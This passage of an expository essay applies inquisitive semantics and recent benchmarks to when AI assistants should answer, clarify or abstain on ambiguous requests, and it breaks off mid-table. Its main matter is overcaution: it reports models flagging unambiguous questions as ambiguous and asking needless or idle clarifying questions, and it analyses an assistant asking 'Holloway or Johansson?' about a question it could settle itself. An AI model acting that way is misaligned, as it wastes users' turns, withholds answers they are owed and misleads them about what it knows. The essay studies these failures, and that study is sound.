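Inquisitive logic defines exactly when settling one question also settles another. In ordinary logic, premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017) describes a logic in which questions can also be premises and conclusions. Statements and a question together entail a second question when, given the statements, any information that settles the first question also settles the second. For example, given that Peter will attend exactly if Maria does, settling whether Peter will attend also settles whether Maria will.

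In the four-point model, the cast lists narrow the possibilities to {w67, w16}. The only states inside that set that settle F are {w67}, {w16} and ∅, and all three settle R, so the film determines the answer. The answer also determines the film, since someone who knows the cast lists and hears that the answer is Johansson can work out that the film is the one from 2016. Neither holds without the cast lists. An assistant that has ruled out none of the four points and learns that the user means the 2016 film ends up in {w16, v16}, where it can't answer her question any more than she can. Unless it can look up the cast, its clarifying question has used up one of her turns without helping her.

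With only two worlds, the model can't represent an assistant that knows the casting of just one film, because learning that Johansson was in the 2016 film rules out v and so reveals the 1967 casting too. Allowing either actor to have voiced either film fixes this and gives four worlds and eight points. An assistant that knows only that Johansson was in the 2016 film then has four points left, two for each film. Asking the user which film she means settles the answer if she says "2016", because both remaining points give Johansson. If she says "1967", the answer is still open, because one point gives Holloway and the other Johansson.

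### Ambiguity for a particular model

Tang's team built their account around assistants with this kind of partial knowledge. They write W(x) for the set of all correct answers to a request x across all its readings, and call the set's size the request's world ambiguity. For the *Jungle Book* request, W(x) = {Holloway, Johansson}, so its world ambiguity is two whichever assistant receives it. M(x) is the set of correct answers that a given model can produce with more than negligible probability. For a model with information about only the 2016 film, M(x) = {Johansson}, so the model ambiguity is one. Tang's team compared models on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions collected by Min's team. Larger and more capable models could generally produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full sets.

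W(x) lists the answers in the table's top row, where the facts are fixed at their true values and only the reading varies. A model's ignorance appears here as answers missing from M(x), whereas in the four-point model it appears as extra points that the model cannot rule out.

Under Tang's rule, a model with only one available answer should give it. But a user who meant the 1967 film would then get "Johansson", which is the wrong answer to her question. An assistant that knows there was an earlier film, but not who was in it, could at least say that its answer is about the 2016 one. M(x) cannot represent that assistant properly because it leaves out readings that a model recognizes but cannot answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

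### What counts as a clarification

Tang's team uses "clarification" to mean a fuller version of the user's question, not a question back to the user. Their uniqueness requirement is that a clarification has a single correct answer, and their faithfulness requirement is that this answer also fits the original request, and so belongs to W(x). Under their answer equivalence rule, fuller versions with the same answer count as one clarification.

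Tang's team removed some of the original AmbigQA annotations for lack of faithfulness. For the question of when *The Haves and the Have Nots* started, annotators had listed the television series (2013), the stage play (2011) and three episodes from 2017. The team kept the series and the play but dropped the episodes, because someone asking when a show started doesn't mean a later episode such as the 105th.

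Together the conditions give a one-to-one match between correct answers and classes of equivalent clarifications. Uniqueness and faithfulness ensure that every clarification leads to exactly one member of W(x). Answer equivalence ensures that all clarifications in a class lead to the same answer and that different classes lead to different answers. The match also requires that every correct answer has at least one clarification, which the proof assumes rather than shows.

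The proof is short because the definition of a class, which uses answer equivalence, already contains most of the result. The result is still useful because it lets a program start from an answer, write a question that picks it out, and check whether that question leads back to the same answer. But answer equivalence identifies readings by their answers alone, so an unrelated question can count as a clarification. For example, Sterling Holloway also voiced Winnie-the-Pooh in Disney's 1966 short film. "Who voiced Winnie-the-Pooh in the 1966 short?" has one answer, and that answer is in W(x), so it qualifies as a clarification of a question about a snake. Tang's team concedes that a valid clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning, but says this doesn't happen in practice because the model writes each clarification with the original question in view.

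### CircleClar

CircleClar is Tang's procedure for estimating M(x) by asking a model questions, without looking inside it. With the default settings for factual questions, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading.
2. Pool the lists and merge answers that mean the same thing.
3. For each candidate answer, have the model write a fuller question to which that candidate is the only answer. The fuller question may not contain the answer unless the original did.
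4. Put each fuller question to the same model ten times.
5. Keep the candidate if it is the single most frequent reply and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Bruce Reitherman, who voiced the boy Mowgli in the 1967 film. For Reitherman, it might write "Who voiced the snake in Disney's first animated *Jungle Book*?" When it answers this question afresh, it answers "Holloway" nine times out of ten, so the procedure removes Reitherman. The other two candidates remain, making the estimate {Holloway, Johansson}. Tang's rule then uses the number of remaining candidates to decide whether the model should abstain, answer or clarify. With three candidates, the procedure takes 39 calls to the model (six for the lists and eleven for each candidate), plus calls to a separate model that judges which answers mean the same.

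Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar with four models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, on their own corrected set of 100 questions (AmbigQA-HQ) and on 96 ambiguous requests for information from databases, taken from the AMBROSIA collection. In AMBROSIA, an "answer" is a query that a database can run. CircleClar had the best F1 score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the scores on AmbigQA-HQ for the two OpenAI models. ICE, a rival method, has the model write several clarifications, answers each one repeatedly and keeps the answers whose probability is high enough.

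| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| One request for a list of answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Fifty separate answers | 55.5 | 61.8 |

Scores in different columns are not comparable, because each model has its own target set, and a more knowledgeable model has more to recover. CircleClar's lead disappears with the stronger model. Its advantage comes mainly from discarding false candidates. With the small model Qwen3-4B, 63.5% of the answers CircleClar kept on AmbigQA-HQ were right, against 39.8% for ICE. GPT-5.5 proposes fewer false candidates, so CircleClar's extra calls gain only 0.4 points over asking once for a list. On AMBROSIA, asking GPT-5.5 once for a list scored 52.0, against 48.6 for CircleClar.

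The comparison is not entirely even. To find which answers a model has available, Tang's team repeatedly gave it the dataset's own clarifications and recorded the answers it produced consistently. CircleClar filters its candidates with almost the same test, which probably helps it match the target. ICE also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its probability threshold separately for each model and dataset to maximize its score.

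CircleClar also did best overall at choosing whether to answer, clarify or abstain. Simply telling a model Tang's rule and asking it to choose gave little consistent improvement over more general instructions. But an assistant can choose the right action and still give wrong answers. One that firmly believes in the swapped world lists Holloway and Johansson. For Holloway, it writes a question about the 2016 film and answers "Holloway" ten times out of ten. It does the same for Johansson with the 1967 film, so both names pass. CircleClar therefore returns {Holloway, Johansson}, which is exactly W(x), and recommends asking the user which film she means. The assistant will then give her the wrong actor for either film.

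Tang and colleagues note that the check cannot catch errors that a model repeats consistently. The swapped assistant also shows that even a perfect set of answers does not record which answer belongs to which reading. The test that Tang and colleagues use to build their target sets would reveal the swap, because the expected answer to its question about the 1967 film is "Holloway". The four-point model also reveals it, because the assistant's state, {v67, v16}, leaves out both points in the true world.

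### Shared answers and multiple answers

Tang's conditions merge readings that have the same answer. The AmbigQA annotators had written six fuller versions of the question of who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart". The answer to four was Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and the answer to the other two was Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it, so the corrected set has two readings.

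The four-point approach also treats such cases as needing no clarification. If Holloway had voiced the snake in both films, the state of an assistant that knew this would lie entirely inside the "Holloway" alternative, settling R but leaving F open. The two approaches count readings differently. For Tang, the request would have only one reading because the same actor voiced the snake in both films, and an assistant that didn't know the cast couldn't tell whether the request had one reading or two. The four-point approach counts two readings whoever was in the cast, and the facts determine only whether the difference between them matters.

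Readings with several correct answers are harder to fit into Tang's scheme. One question asks who "the girl" is in ZZ Top's video for "Legs". AmbigQA had one reading for a salesgirl and another for the "Eliminator girls", with three names. The second reading violates uniqueness, so Tang's team split it by appearance into the dark-haired girl, the girl wearing black and the girl wearing red. The singular "girl" supports the split. If the question had been "Who are the girls in the video?", splitting it would break one request into several, which is why they rejected the annotators' treatment of "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" They could instead treat the complete list of names as one answer to the plural question.

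That remedy does not work when any one of several answers will do. Suppose a user asks, "What is a song from *The Jungle Book*?" "The Bare Necessities" is in both films, so an assistant that knows this can answer at once. Under Tang's definitions, however, W(x) contains every song from either film, so the request counts as highly ambiguous and a model that knows several of the songs should ask for clarification. Naming the film doesn't help, because "What is a song from the 1967 film?" still has several correct answers and so fails the uniqueness requirement. "Which song does the bear sing about the simple life?" meets that requirement but is a different question from the one the user asked.

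Inquisitive semantics handles such requests because its alternatives may overlap. Suppose, contrary to fact, that the 2016 film had kept only one of two songs from the 1967 film, and that the assistant doesn't know which. The remake kept "The Bare Necessities" in world a and "Trust in Me" in world b. Combining the worlds with the films again gives four points. "The Bare Necessities" is a correct answer in {a67, b67, a16} and "Trust in Me" in {a67, b67, b16}. These alternatives share a67 and b67 because both songs are in the 1967 film. If the user says "1967", the assistant can name either song, but if she says "2016", it still has to find out which song the remake kept.

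Requests for a particular name or date seldom have this form, so the problem casts little doubt on Tang's results for AmbigQA, but it does limit their rule for when to ask. A count of correct answers cannot distinguish a user who wants one particular answer from a user who would accept any of them. The test s ∈ R makes this distinction by checking whether the assistant's state s lies inside some alternative, that is, whether a single answer would be correct at every point the assistant has not ruled out.

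## When a reply should have settled the question

Suppose the user names the film and asks, "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 *Jungle Book*?" An assistant that knows the cast replies, "Holloway or Johansson?" It should have told her it was Johansson, even though it said nothing false. Groenendijk and Roelofsen proposed rules of conversation that explain why. They built on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained much of what people convey beyond their literal words by assuming that speakers cooperate. Their rules cover the issues a speaker raises as well as the information she gives.

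The rules are meant for conversations whose purpose is to exchange information. Each participant has a private information state. The conversation also has a common ground, the state that represents what the participants have publicly established. The common ground starts with every possibility and shrinks as people make statements that nobody disputes.

In the four-point model, w marks the true casting and v the swapped one. If the user doesn't name the film, the common ground contains all four points. The assistant knows both casts, so its own knowledge still leaves only {w67, w16} open. The user watched the 2016 film, so hers leaves {w16, v16}. The answer to her question, R, is "Holloway" at {w67, v16} and "Johansson" at {w16, v67}.

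### Two kinds of sincerity

Groenendijk and Roelofsen divide sincerity into two requirements:

- Informative sincerity: a speaker's sentence should rule out only possibilities that her own state already rules out.
- Inquisitive sincerity: if a sentence raises an issue relative to the common ground, it should also raise that issue relative to the speaker's own state. In other words, she should not be able to settle it herself.

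Informative sincerity is ordinary truthfulness. The argument for inquisitive sincerity goes as follows:

1. Suppose a speaker raises an issue that her own information settles. Then she could sincerely make a statement that settles it completely.
2. By raising the issue, she gives the conversation a goal, which is to settle it.
3. Her statement would have achieved that goal directly.
4. If her sentence also conveyed some information, the statement would have conveyed it too, because any state that settles an issue includes the information in the sentence that raised it.
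5. The statement would therefore have added more to the common ground.
6. So a speaker who wants to add to the common ground will make the statement and not raise the issue.

An earlier draft by Groenendijk and Roelofsen adds that a question can increase what everyone knows only if somebody can settle it and somebody else cannot. A speaker who already knows the answer therefore takes a risk, because she is relying on another participant not to know it and usually can't tell whether this is so. An assistant doesn't face this risk, because the user has just asked. The main point, however, is stronger for an assistant, since the user has said that she wants the answer.

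The weakest step is the fifth, which assumes that a statement by the speaker is worth as much as an answer from the hearer. *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry* (Habgood-Coote, 2025) discusses the philosopher Arianna Falbo's example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but still asks a colleague whether it is the left or the right. Announcing "It's the left one" would not give her the independent check she wants. An assistant about to delete a folder might reasonably ask for confirmation for the same reason. The user who wants to know about the snake has no independent knowledge of the cast to offer, so the fifth step holds in her case.

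Groenendijk and Roelofsen list three exceptions. Examiners and people who ask rhetorical questions can already answer them, and a polite speaker may ask a suggestive question instead of stating the answer. An assistant tutoring a student in film history can therefore ask "Who voiced Kaa in 2016?" without fault. A grader has to identify the kind of conversation before applying the rule.

An assistant may also mislead the user by raising a question it can settle. Whitcomb (2017), in *One Kind of Asking*, argues that when people ask in order to find something out, they should ask only if they don't know the answer. Hearers assume that speakers follow this norm. Whitcomb imagines a professor who has studied psychometrics for years and wants to stay off a committee that requires some knowledge of it. He asks his dean, "What's psychometrics?", and the dean concludes that the professor doesn't know.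 In the same way, "Holloway or Johansson?" suggests to the user that the assistant is unsure of the cast.

The norm concerns knowledge, not belief. Whitcomb points out that "I believe that it reached freezing last night, but did it?" makes sense if the hearer knows the answer, whereas "I know it reached freezing last night, but did it?" does not. So an assistant that only suspects that the user means the 2016 film can sincerely ask her which film she means, though the question may not be worth her time.

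People judging whether a sentence is true can miss that it leaves open a question the speaker could have settled. In *Diagnosing Truth, Interactive Sincerity, and Depictive Sincerity*, Coppock and Brochhagen (2013) found that people shown four objects, for example, consistently judge "There are at least three" to be true. Yet a speaker who says "at least three" usually suggests that she doesn't know the exact number. Coppock, Ciardelli and Roelofsen (2015) explain that the 2013 paper attributes this suggestion to a sincerity rule, which covers the alternatives a sentence introduces as well as its information. Someone who can see all four objects would break the rule by saying "at least three", but people would still judge her sentence true. Truth judgments can detect some faults of this kind, since people did not consistently accept "There are at most five".

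### Keeping to the question

Sincerity alone permits irrelevant replies. An assistant asked about the snake could sincerely say that Paris is in France. To exclude such replies, Groenendijk and Roelofsen define compliance, a strict relation between a reply φ and the sentence ψ that it responds to. φ is compliant with ψ if it meets two conditions:

1. Every alternative in φ is the union of a set of alternatives in ψ.
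2. For every alternative α in ψ, the part of α that is compatible with the information in φ, α ∩ info(φ), lies inside some alternative in φ.

The first condition keeps the reply on the subject. Suppose Ann asks whether Alf is going to a party. "Yes" picks out one of her two alternatives. "Alf and Bea are both going" fails because it picks out only part of the "yes" alternative. Groenendijk and Roelofsen rule out the extra information, even when it seems helpful, because it creates an unnecessary risk of disagreement. Ann may know that Bea is staying at home and reject the reply, although she would have accepted a plain "yes".

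The second condition rules out replies that make the question harder. Suppose Ann says, "Tell me whether Alf is going or whether Bea is going. Either will do." Any one of four answers would satisfy her: Alf is going, Alf isn't going, Bea is going, or Bea isn't going. The counter-question "Is Alf going?" meets the first condition because both of its possible answers are among those four. It fails the second because somebody who knows only that Bea is going could have answered Ann's question but can't answer the new one.

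A compliant reply settles all or part of an issue, replaces it with an easier part of the same issue, or does some of both. It is optimally compliant if it asserts exactly one of the original alternatives and raises no further issue.

Groenendijk and Roelofsen's advice for choosing among compliant replies is "Say More, Ask Less!" They call one reply at least as homogeneous as another if it is at least as informative and at most as inquisitive. A reply is at least as informative as another if it rules something out in every state where the other does, and at most as inquisitive if it raises an issue only in states where the other does.

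Suppose Ann wants to know both whether Alf is going to a party and whether Bea is. Her question has four complete answers. "Bea is going" rules out two of them, while "If Alf goes, Bea goes" rules out only one, so the first is the better reply if the speaker knows it's true. If the speaker can't give any information, "If Alf goes, will Bea go?" is a better counter-question than "Will Bea go?" Ann has just asked about Bea, so she is unlikely to know whether Bea is going, but she may well know whether the two friends go to parties together.

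Sincerity has to limit the preference for saying more and asking less. By the definition of homogeneity, a contradiction outranks every other sentence because it rules out every possibility and raises no questions. A grader that applied this preference without checking whether assistants had grounds for what they said would therefore give contradictions its highest mark.

### The verdicts on the five replies

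The table applies these rules to the request with the missing film. The assistant knows both casts, and the user watched the 2016 film but has not said so. The verdicts were calculated from Groenendijk and Roelofsen's published definitions, which were not written for AI assistants. The table lists the "or" answer as a reply that raises an issue.

| Reply | Sincere? | Compliant, given the common ground? | Result for the user |
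|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer ("Sterling Holloway") | no | yes | she accepts a wrong answer |
| Clarifying question | yes | no | she can get the answer in the next turn |
| Answer for every reading | yes | no | she has the answer |
| "Or" answer | yes | yes | her question is still open |
| "Might" answer | yes | yes, trivially | her question is still open |

The bare answer is optimally compliant because it picks out the alternative {w67, v16}. But it rules out w16, which the assistant has not ruled out, so it violates informative sincerity. It would do so even if the user had watched the 1967 film and the answer were correct, because the assistant would still have been guessing.

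The clarifying question, F, asks the user to choose between {w67, v67} and {w16, v16}. Neither set is a union of alternatives in R, and neither alternative in R lies inside one of F's, so F fails both conditions. (Groenendijk and Roelofsen also define an internal common ground, which contains every point that at least one participant has not ruled out. Here it leaves out only v67, and F still fails both conditions.)

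The answer for every reading asserts {w67, w16}. It meets the second condition but fails the first, because it contains one point from each alternative in R. It doesn't settle R by itself either, but it does for this user, because combining it with her own state, {w16, v16}, leaves only w16.

If the "or" answer raises an issue, it has the same alternatives as R, so the assistant asks the user her own question. Compliance permits this because every sentence is compliant with itself, though Groenendijk and Roelofsen call an equivalent reply the "least compliant" one. The answer doesn't break inquisitive sincerity either, because an assistant that cannot tell which film she means cannot settle R. If the "or" answer is a plain statement, it rules out none of the four points and raises no issue. It then breaks another of their rules, the significance maxim, which requires every contribution to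 be informative or inquisitive relative to the common ground. In a larger model where a third actor is possible, the "or" statement would at least rule that actor out. The "might" answer, on its usual reading, also breaks the significance maxim by being neither informative nor inquisitive.

The natural complaint about the "or" answer is that it says too little, since the assistant knows which actor goes with which film but doesn't say. "Say More" expresses this complaint, but the formal rule doesn't support it. The rule ranks only compliant replies, and a reply that gives the answer for every reading is not compliant. R itself is the only reply in the model that is sincere, significant and compliant. If we judge compliance against the common ground, an assistant that followed the rules exactly would repeat the user's question.

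The rules give sensible results once the user has named the 2016 film. The common ground is then {w16, v16}, and the assistant's state is {w16}. "Holloway or Johansson?" now raises an issue that the assistant can settle, so it breaks inquisitive sincerity. The plain statement "It was Holloway or Johansson" doesn't break that rule, because it raises no issue, but it gives too little information. "Say More" applies here, because "Johansson" is sincere, compliant and more informative.

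### Whose information counts

Under the compliance test, the clarifying question about the ambiguous request wrongly counts as irrelevant because the common ground contains neither the cast lists nor the user's choice of film. Without the cast lists, knowing which film she means doesn't help identify the actor. Groenendijk and Roelofsen knew that useful replies could fail their test. In their example, someone asks "Will Alf go to the party?" and gets the reply "Will Bea go?" The two questions are logically independent, so the reply isn't compliant. But it is a good reply if the second speaker can follow a "yes" with "Then Alf goes as well."

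After comments by Dustin Tucker, who had pointed out that non-compliant replies are often good ones, Groenendijk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Compliance and non-compliant strategies*, worked out when such a counter-question makes sense. They set three conditions on the state of the person who asks it:

- It does not settle the original question.
- It does not settle the counter-question.
- Given at least one answer to the counter-question, it would settle the original question.

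A question can be a sensible reply to another question even if their subjects differ. "Will it rain in Tel Aviv?" is a sensible reply to "Will Alf go to the party?" if the speaker knows that Alf lives in Jerusalem, would have to come by motorbike and won't make the trip for a wet garden party. A listener who doesn't know this has to imagine some such connection. A grader checking whether a clarifying question is relevant has to do the same, which is easy for "Which film?" and harder for specialized requests.

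The question "Which film do you mean?" meets all three conditions if the assistant knows both casts, because either answer would settle R. It also meets them if the assistant knows only the 2016 cast. If the assistant knows neither cast, the question fails the third condition.

A counter-question can also be bad because it is too closely related to the original. Groenendijk and Roelofsen consider two replies to the question "Will Alf go to the party?" Replying "Who else will go?" may indirectly reveal something about Alf. Replying "Who will go?" is bad because a complete answer would have to include whether Alf will go, which the first speaker has just said she doesn't know. An assistant would make the same mistake if it asked, "Which film do you mean, and who voiced the snake in it?"

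The same paper covers replies such as "He will go if Bea does", which state the connection between two questions instead of asking the second one. A reply that answers every reading of a question is of this kind, since it is equivalent to "If you mean the 1967 film, it was Holloway, and if you mean the 2016 film, it was Johansson." So a clarifying question and a reply that answers every reading both rely on the same connection between the film and the actor.

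Groenendijk and Roelofsen's first paper also defines what a sentence means relative to a state, where its alternatives are the largest parts of that state that settle it. This lets us test compliance against each participant's information. In the assistant's state, {w67, w16}, R and F both have the alternatives {w67} and {w16}, so they are the same issue there and the clarifying question is compliant. In the user's state, {w16, v16}, R has the alternatives {w16} and {v16}. The answer for every reading picks out {w16}, so that answer is optimally compliant for her.

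If we exchange the two states, both replies look pointless. The user already knows which film she means, so F raises no issue in her state, and the assistant already knows the casts, so the answer for every reading gives it no new information. People generally ask for information they lack and state information they have, so we should judge a question by what its answer would do for the asker and a statement by what it does for the hearer. Neither of Groenendijk and Roelofsen's papers states this rule, but it follows naturally from their definitions and from the 2010 conditions on counter-questions.

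A grader should not use information that only it has to decide whether a reply should have settled a question. Suppose a test gives "Scarlett Johansson" as the reference answer because its author was thinking of the 2016 film. If the grader uses that information to fault the assistant for asking which film the user means, it is treating its own knowledge as the assistant's.

Whether a reply settles the question also depends on what the user knows and has in mind, which a grader usually has to guess. If she doesn't know that there are two films and has no particular one in mind, a reply that answers every reading gives her useful information but leaves both w67 and w16 open, so it doesn't settle her question. A test that scores replies by whether they settle the question therefore has to specify what the imagined user knows.

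Habgood-Coote treats asking a question as proposing that speaker and hearer jointly arrive at an answer. The norm is that one should not ask a question if both already have common knowledge of the answer, meaning that both know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. This norm rightly permits the surgeon's question, because her colleague has not yet confirmed which kidney it is. But it also permits an assistant that knows the film and the cast to ask "Holloway or Johansson?", because the user doesn't know the answer. Habgood-Coote could still object that ordinary questions presuppose a speaker who doesn't know and a hearer who does, and that both presuppositions are false here, but that objection again depends on what each participant knows separately. In *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb apply the standard to the individual. They hold that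 it is rational to inquire into a question only if one's own background information evokes it, which means roughly that the information raises the question without answering it.

### What the assistant knows, could look up or should know

If only the assistant's current state counts, it should have settled R exactly when that state is a member of R. This standard is clear but hard to apply, because knowledge can be difficult to retrieve. Groenendijk and Roelofsen assume that all participants are aware of what they take themselves to know, but a language model may name the right actor when asked one way and fail when asked another. Whitcomb considers a schoolboy who knows the answer to an exam question, is convinced that he doesn't, and asks the teacher. He concludes that the boy breaks the norm but that we excuse him. A practical test for an assistant is whether it consistently gives the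 answer when asked the fully specified question. Tang's team asked a model such questions to find out which answers it had available.

Judging by the assistant's current state also favors ignorance. An assistant that knows the two names but doesn't know who was in which film can sincerely ask "Holloway or Johansson?" even after the user has named the film, while one that knows the cast cannot. If inquisitive sincerity were the only standard, a developer could raise an assistant's score by making it know less.

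Groenendijk and Roelofsen's rules close part of this gap by requiring participants to absorb into their own states any statement to which nobody objects. If the user said ten messages ago that she had just watched the 2016 remake, and clearly means that film now, the common ground already rules out the 1967 film. The assistant's state should rule it out too, even if the assistant has lost track of what she said.

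When the missing information isn't in the conversation, a search tool can supply the film's cast but can seldom identify which film the user means. An assistant with access to her viewing history might find the film there, but she may prefer answering a short question to having her account searched. So it is fair to criticize an assistant for not looking up the cast, but seldom for not looking up which film she meant. The criticism also needs a limit, since an assistant with unlimited time could look up almost anything.

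The philosopher Sanford Goldberg offers one way to set the limit in *Should have known* (2017), where he argues that a person should have known something if others legitimately expect her to know it and she doesn't, even if her evidence at the time didn't put her in a position to know it. Such expectations can come from a shared social practice or from general moral and epistemic standards. His *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021) includes expectations that someone has completed an inquiry or consulted experts. If a company advertises an assistant as one that searches the web, a user can reasonably expect it to check a cast list before saying it isn't sure.

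*Evidence you should have had and resistance* objects that this makes the standard depend too much on society. Doctors, for example, are subject to expectations that come with their role, but the paper argues that a bad social norm could then distort what counts as good evidence. The same worry applies to assistants. If users got used to assistants that never check anything, failing to check would stop being a fault, and if advertising led users to expect assistants to know everything, every honest question would become a fault. Goldberg's requirement that expectations be legitimate is meant to exclude such cases, but someone still has to decide which expectations are legitimate.

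Another of Goldberg's examples suggests how to separate a fault in someone's conduct from a fault in their belief. Jackie goes shopping and believes that she and Jill need only apples. They also need milk, and Jill thinks Jackie should have known this. According to *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, Goldberg concludes that Jackie behaved irresponsibly and that her belief is itself defective. Evidentialists, who judge a belief by the evidence the person has, can accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

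A grader can likewise judge a reply's sincerity by what the assistant knew, including everything the user had told it, and record a failure to look something up as a separate fault. Suppose two assistants reply "Holloway or Johansson?" to the user who named the 2016 film. One knew the cast and should have stated what it knew. The other didn't know the cast, so its question was sincere, but it had a search tool and should have used it. A single mark for "failed to settle the question" would hide this difference from developers, who would need to correct the two assistants in different ways.

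## Clarifying questions and answers for every reading

A sincere clarifying question can still be useless, because whether it helps depends on the alternatives it offers. An assistant trying to identify an actor may not know which film the user means or whether she wants a long or short answer, but asking her about length won't help it find the actor.

### What makes a clarifying question good

"Who played Annie?" is a better example here than the question about the snake, because it has three readings. Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in the 1999 film and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 film. Suppose the assistant knows all three casts and the user has one of these films in mind. "Do you mean the 1982, the 1999 or the 2014 film?" is then a good question because its alternatives meet three conditions:

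- They cover the live readings, meaning those the assistant has not ruled out. "The 1982 film or the 2014 one?" gives a user who watched the 1999 film nothing to choose.
- They lead to different answers. Each alternative, added to what the assistant knows, settles the request, and no two settle it in the same way.
- The user can choose among them, because her own information settles the question.

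These conditions are an original application of the theory's definitions. Here are three questions that break the condition about different answers:

- Too coarse: "Was it a film from before 2000 or after?" If the user says "before", the assistant still can't choose between Quinn and Morton.
- Too fine: "Was it the 1982 film, the 1999 film, the 2014 film in the cinema or the 2014 film on DVD?" Wallis plays Annie in the cinema and on the DVD, so the last distinction can't affect the answer.
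- Idle: "Would you like just the name or a full sentence?" All three films remain possible whatever she says.

A coarse question at least makes progress. Compliance, applied to the assistant's information, allows coarse questions but rules out fine and idle ones. A fine question takes a little of the user's attention, while an idle one uses up a whole turn.

The user's information matters as much as the assistant's. "Was it John Huston's film, Rob Marshall's or Will Gluck's?" separates the same three films as the question about years, so the two questions raise the same issue for an assistant that knows the directors. But a user who remembers only that the film was fairly new can answer only the question about years. Saparina and Lapata's *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives a harder case, from a conversation about the history of Silesia. A user asks what other state ruled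 it, and the assistant asks whether she means in the 9th century. She would have to reply that she means the 14th, but she may not know enough history to say so.

Two recent benchmarks contain parts of these conditions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives each ambiguous request a hidden list of readings and the variables that separate them, such as whether a contestant is male or female. A program tries to match the assistant's question to one of these variables. If none matches, the question counts as "unsupported" and the assistant loses points. Ta's team also dropped requests for which clarification would not change the answer.

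*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) represents what the user meant as the smallest set of specifications that leaves a single answer. Its catalogue of mistakes includes real examples similar to the faulty questions above. In one kind, a simulated user explained that "why" referred to capability, not motivation, but the model kept dividing capability into finer variants. In another, models asked about formatting when the ambiguity concerned the facts.

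### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie tested whether models that can recognize an ambiguous question also ask a clarifying question about it. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Annotators had labeled 425 of these unambiguous and 575 ambiguous, and had rewritten the ambiguous ones as 2,460 fuller questions with one reading each. Su and Cardie ran the test on six OpenAI models, two Claude 3.5 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

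Su and Cardie tested the models in three settings. In the first, they measured how accurately the models answered the questions. In the second, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, GPT-5 nano recorded whether each of the models' responses contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the table shows the results without them. The rates for calling unambiguous questions ambiguous are calculated from the published accuracies.

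| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
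| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suggest that training rewards direct answers more than expressions of doubt.

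The models' ability to recognize ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because most of them called many questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so almost as often for unambiguous questions as for ambiguous ones. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which separated the two best, had a gap of only 24 points. GPT-4o called 65% of the fuller rewrites ambiguous, so it would have asked users many needless questions if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous. The two models that asked for clarification most often on unambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B, did so slightly more often than on ambiguous ones.

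The clarification rates are also somewhat uncertain. Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. The judge's labels are inconsistent too. On ambiguous questions, it labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labeled pure answers, but only 91.7% were. Even if every unexplained reply contained a clarifying question that the judge missed, GPT-4.1 would have asked one only about 8% of the time.

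The retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made clarifying questions rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and four other models stopped asking. With the passages, six of the ten models recognized fewer ambiguous questions, while eight recognized more unambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models treat the passages mainly as a sign that a question is answerable. That seems too pessimistic, because for nine of the ten models the passages widened the gap between how often they correctly labeled ambiguous questions as ambiguous and how often they mislabeled unambiguous ones. The passages apparently helped models tell the two kinds of question apart, even though they made models less likely to ask for clarification.

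A model may also detect an ambiguity but misidentify its source. The models attributed ambiguity to names shared by several people or things more often than people did, and to unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", less often. A clarifying question about the wrong source is unlikely to resolve the ambiguity.

### Newer models and developers' guidance

The models in that comparison are old now. Dutta and colleagues tested the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though their developers have since released later models. The simulated user in this test reveals only the specifications that define what she meant. She corrects the assistant if it answers under the wrong reading, answers its relevant questions, and tells it to use its best judgment if a question is irrelevant. A conversation can last ten turns.

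Without special instructions, both models usually answered first. The table shows how instructions changed GPT-5.4's behavior on AmbigQA. All figures except the percentages are averages per conversation. Irrelevant questions count less early on, when the assistant knows little about what the user wants.

| Instructions | Final accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these faults |
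|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
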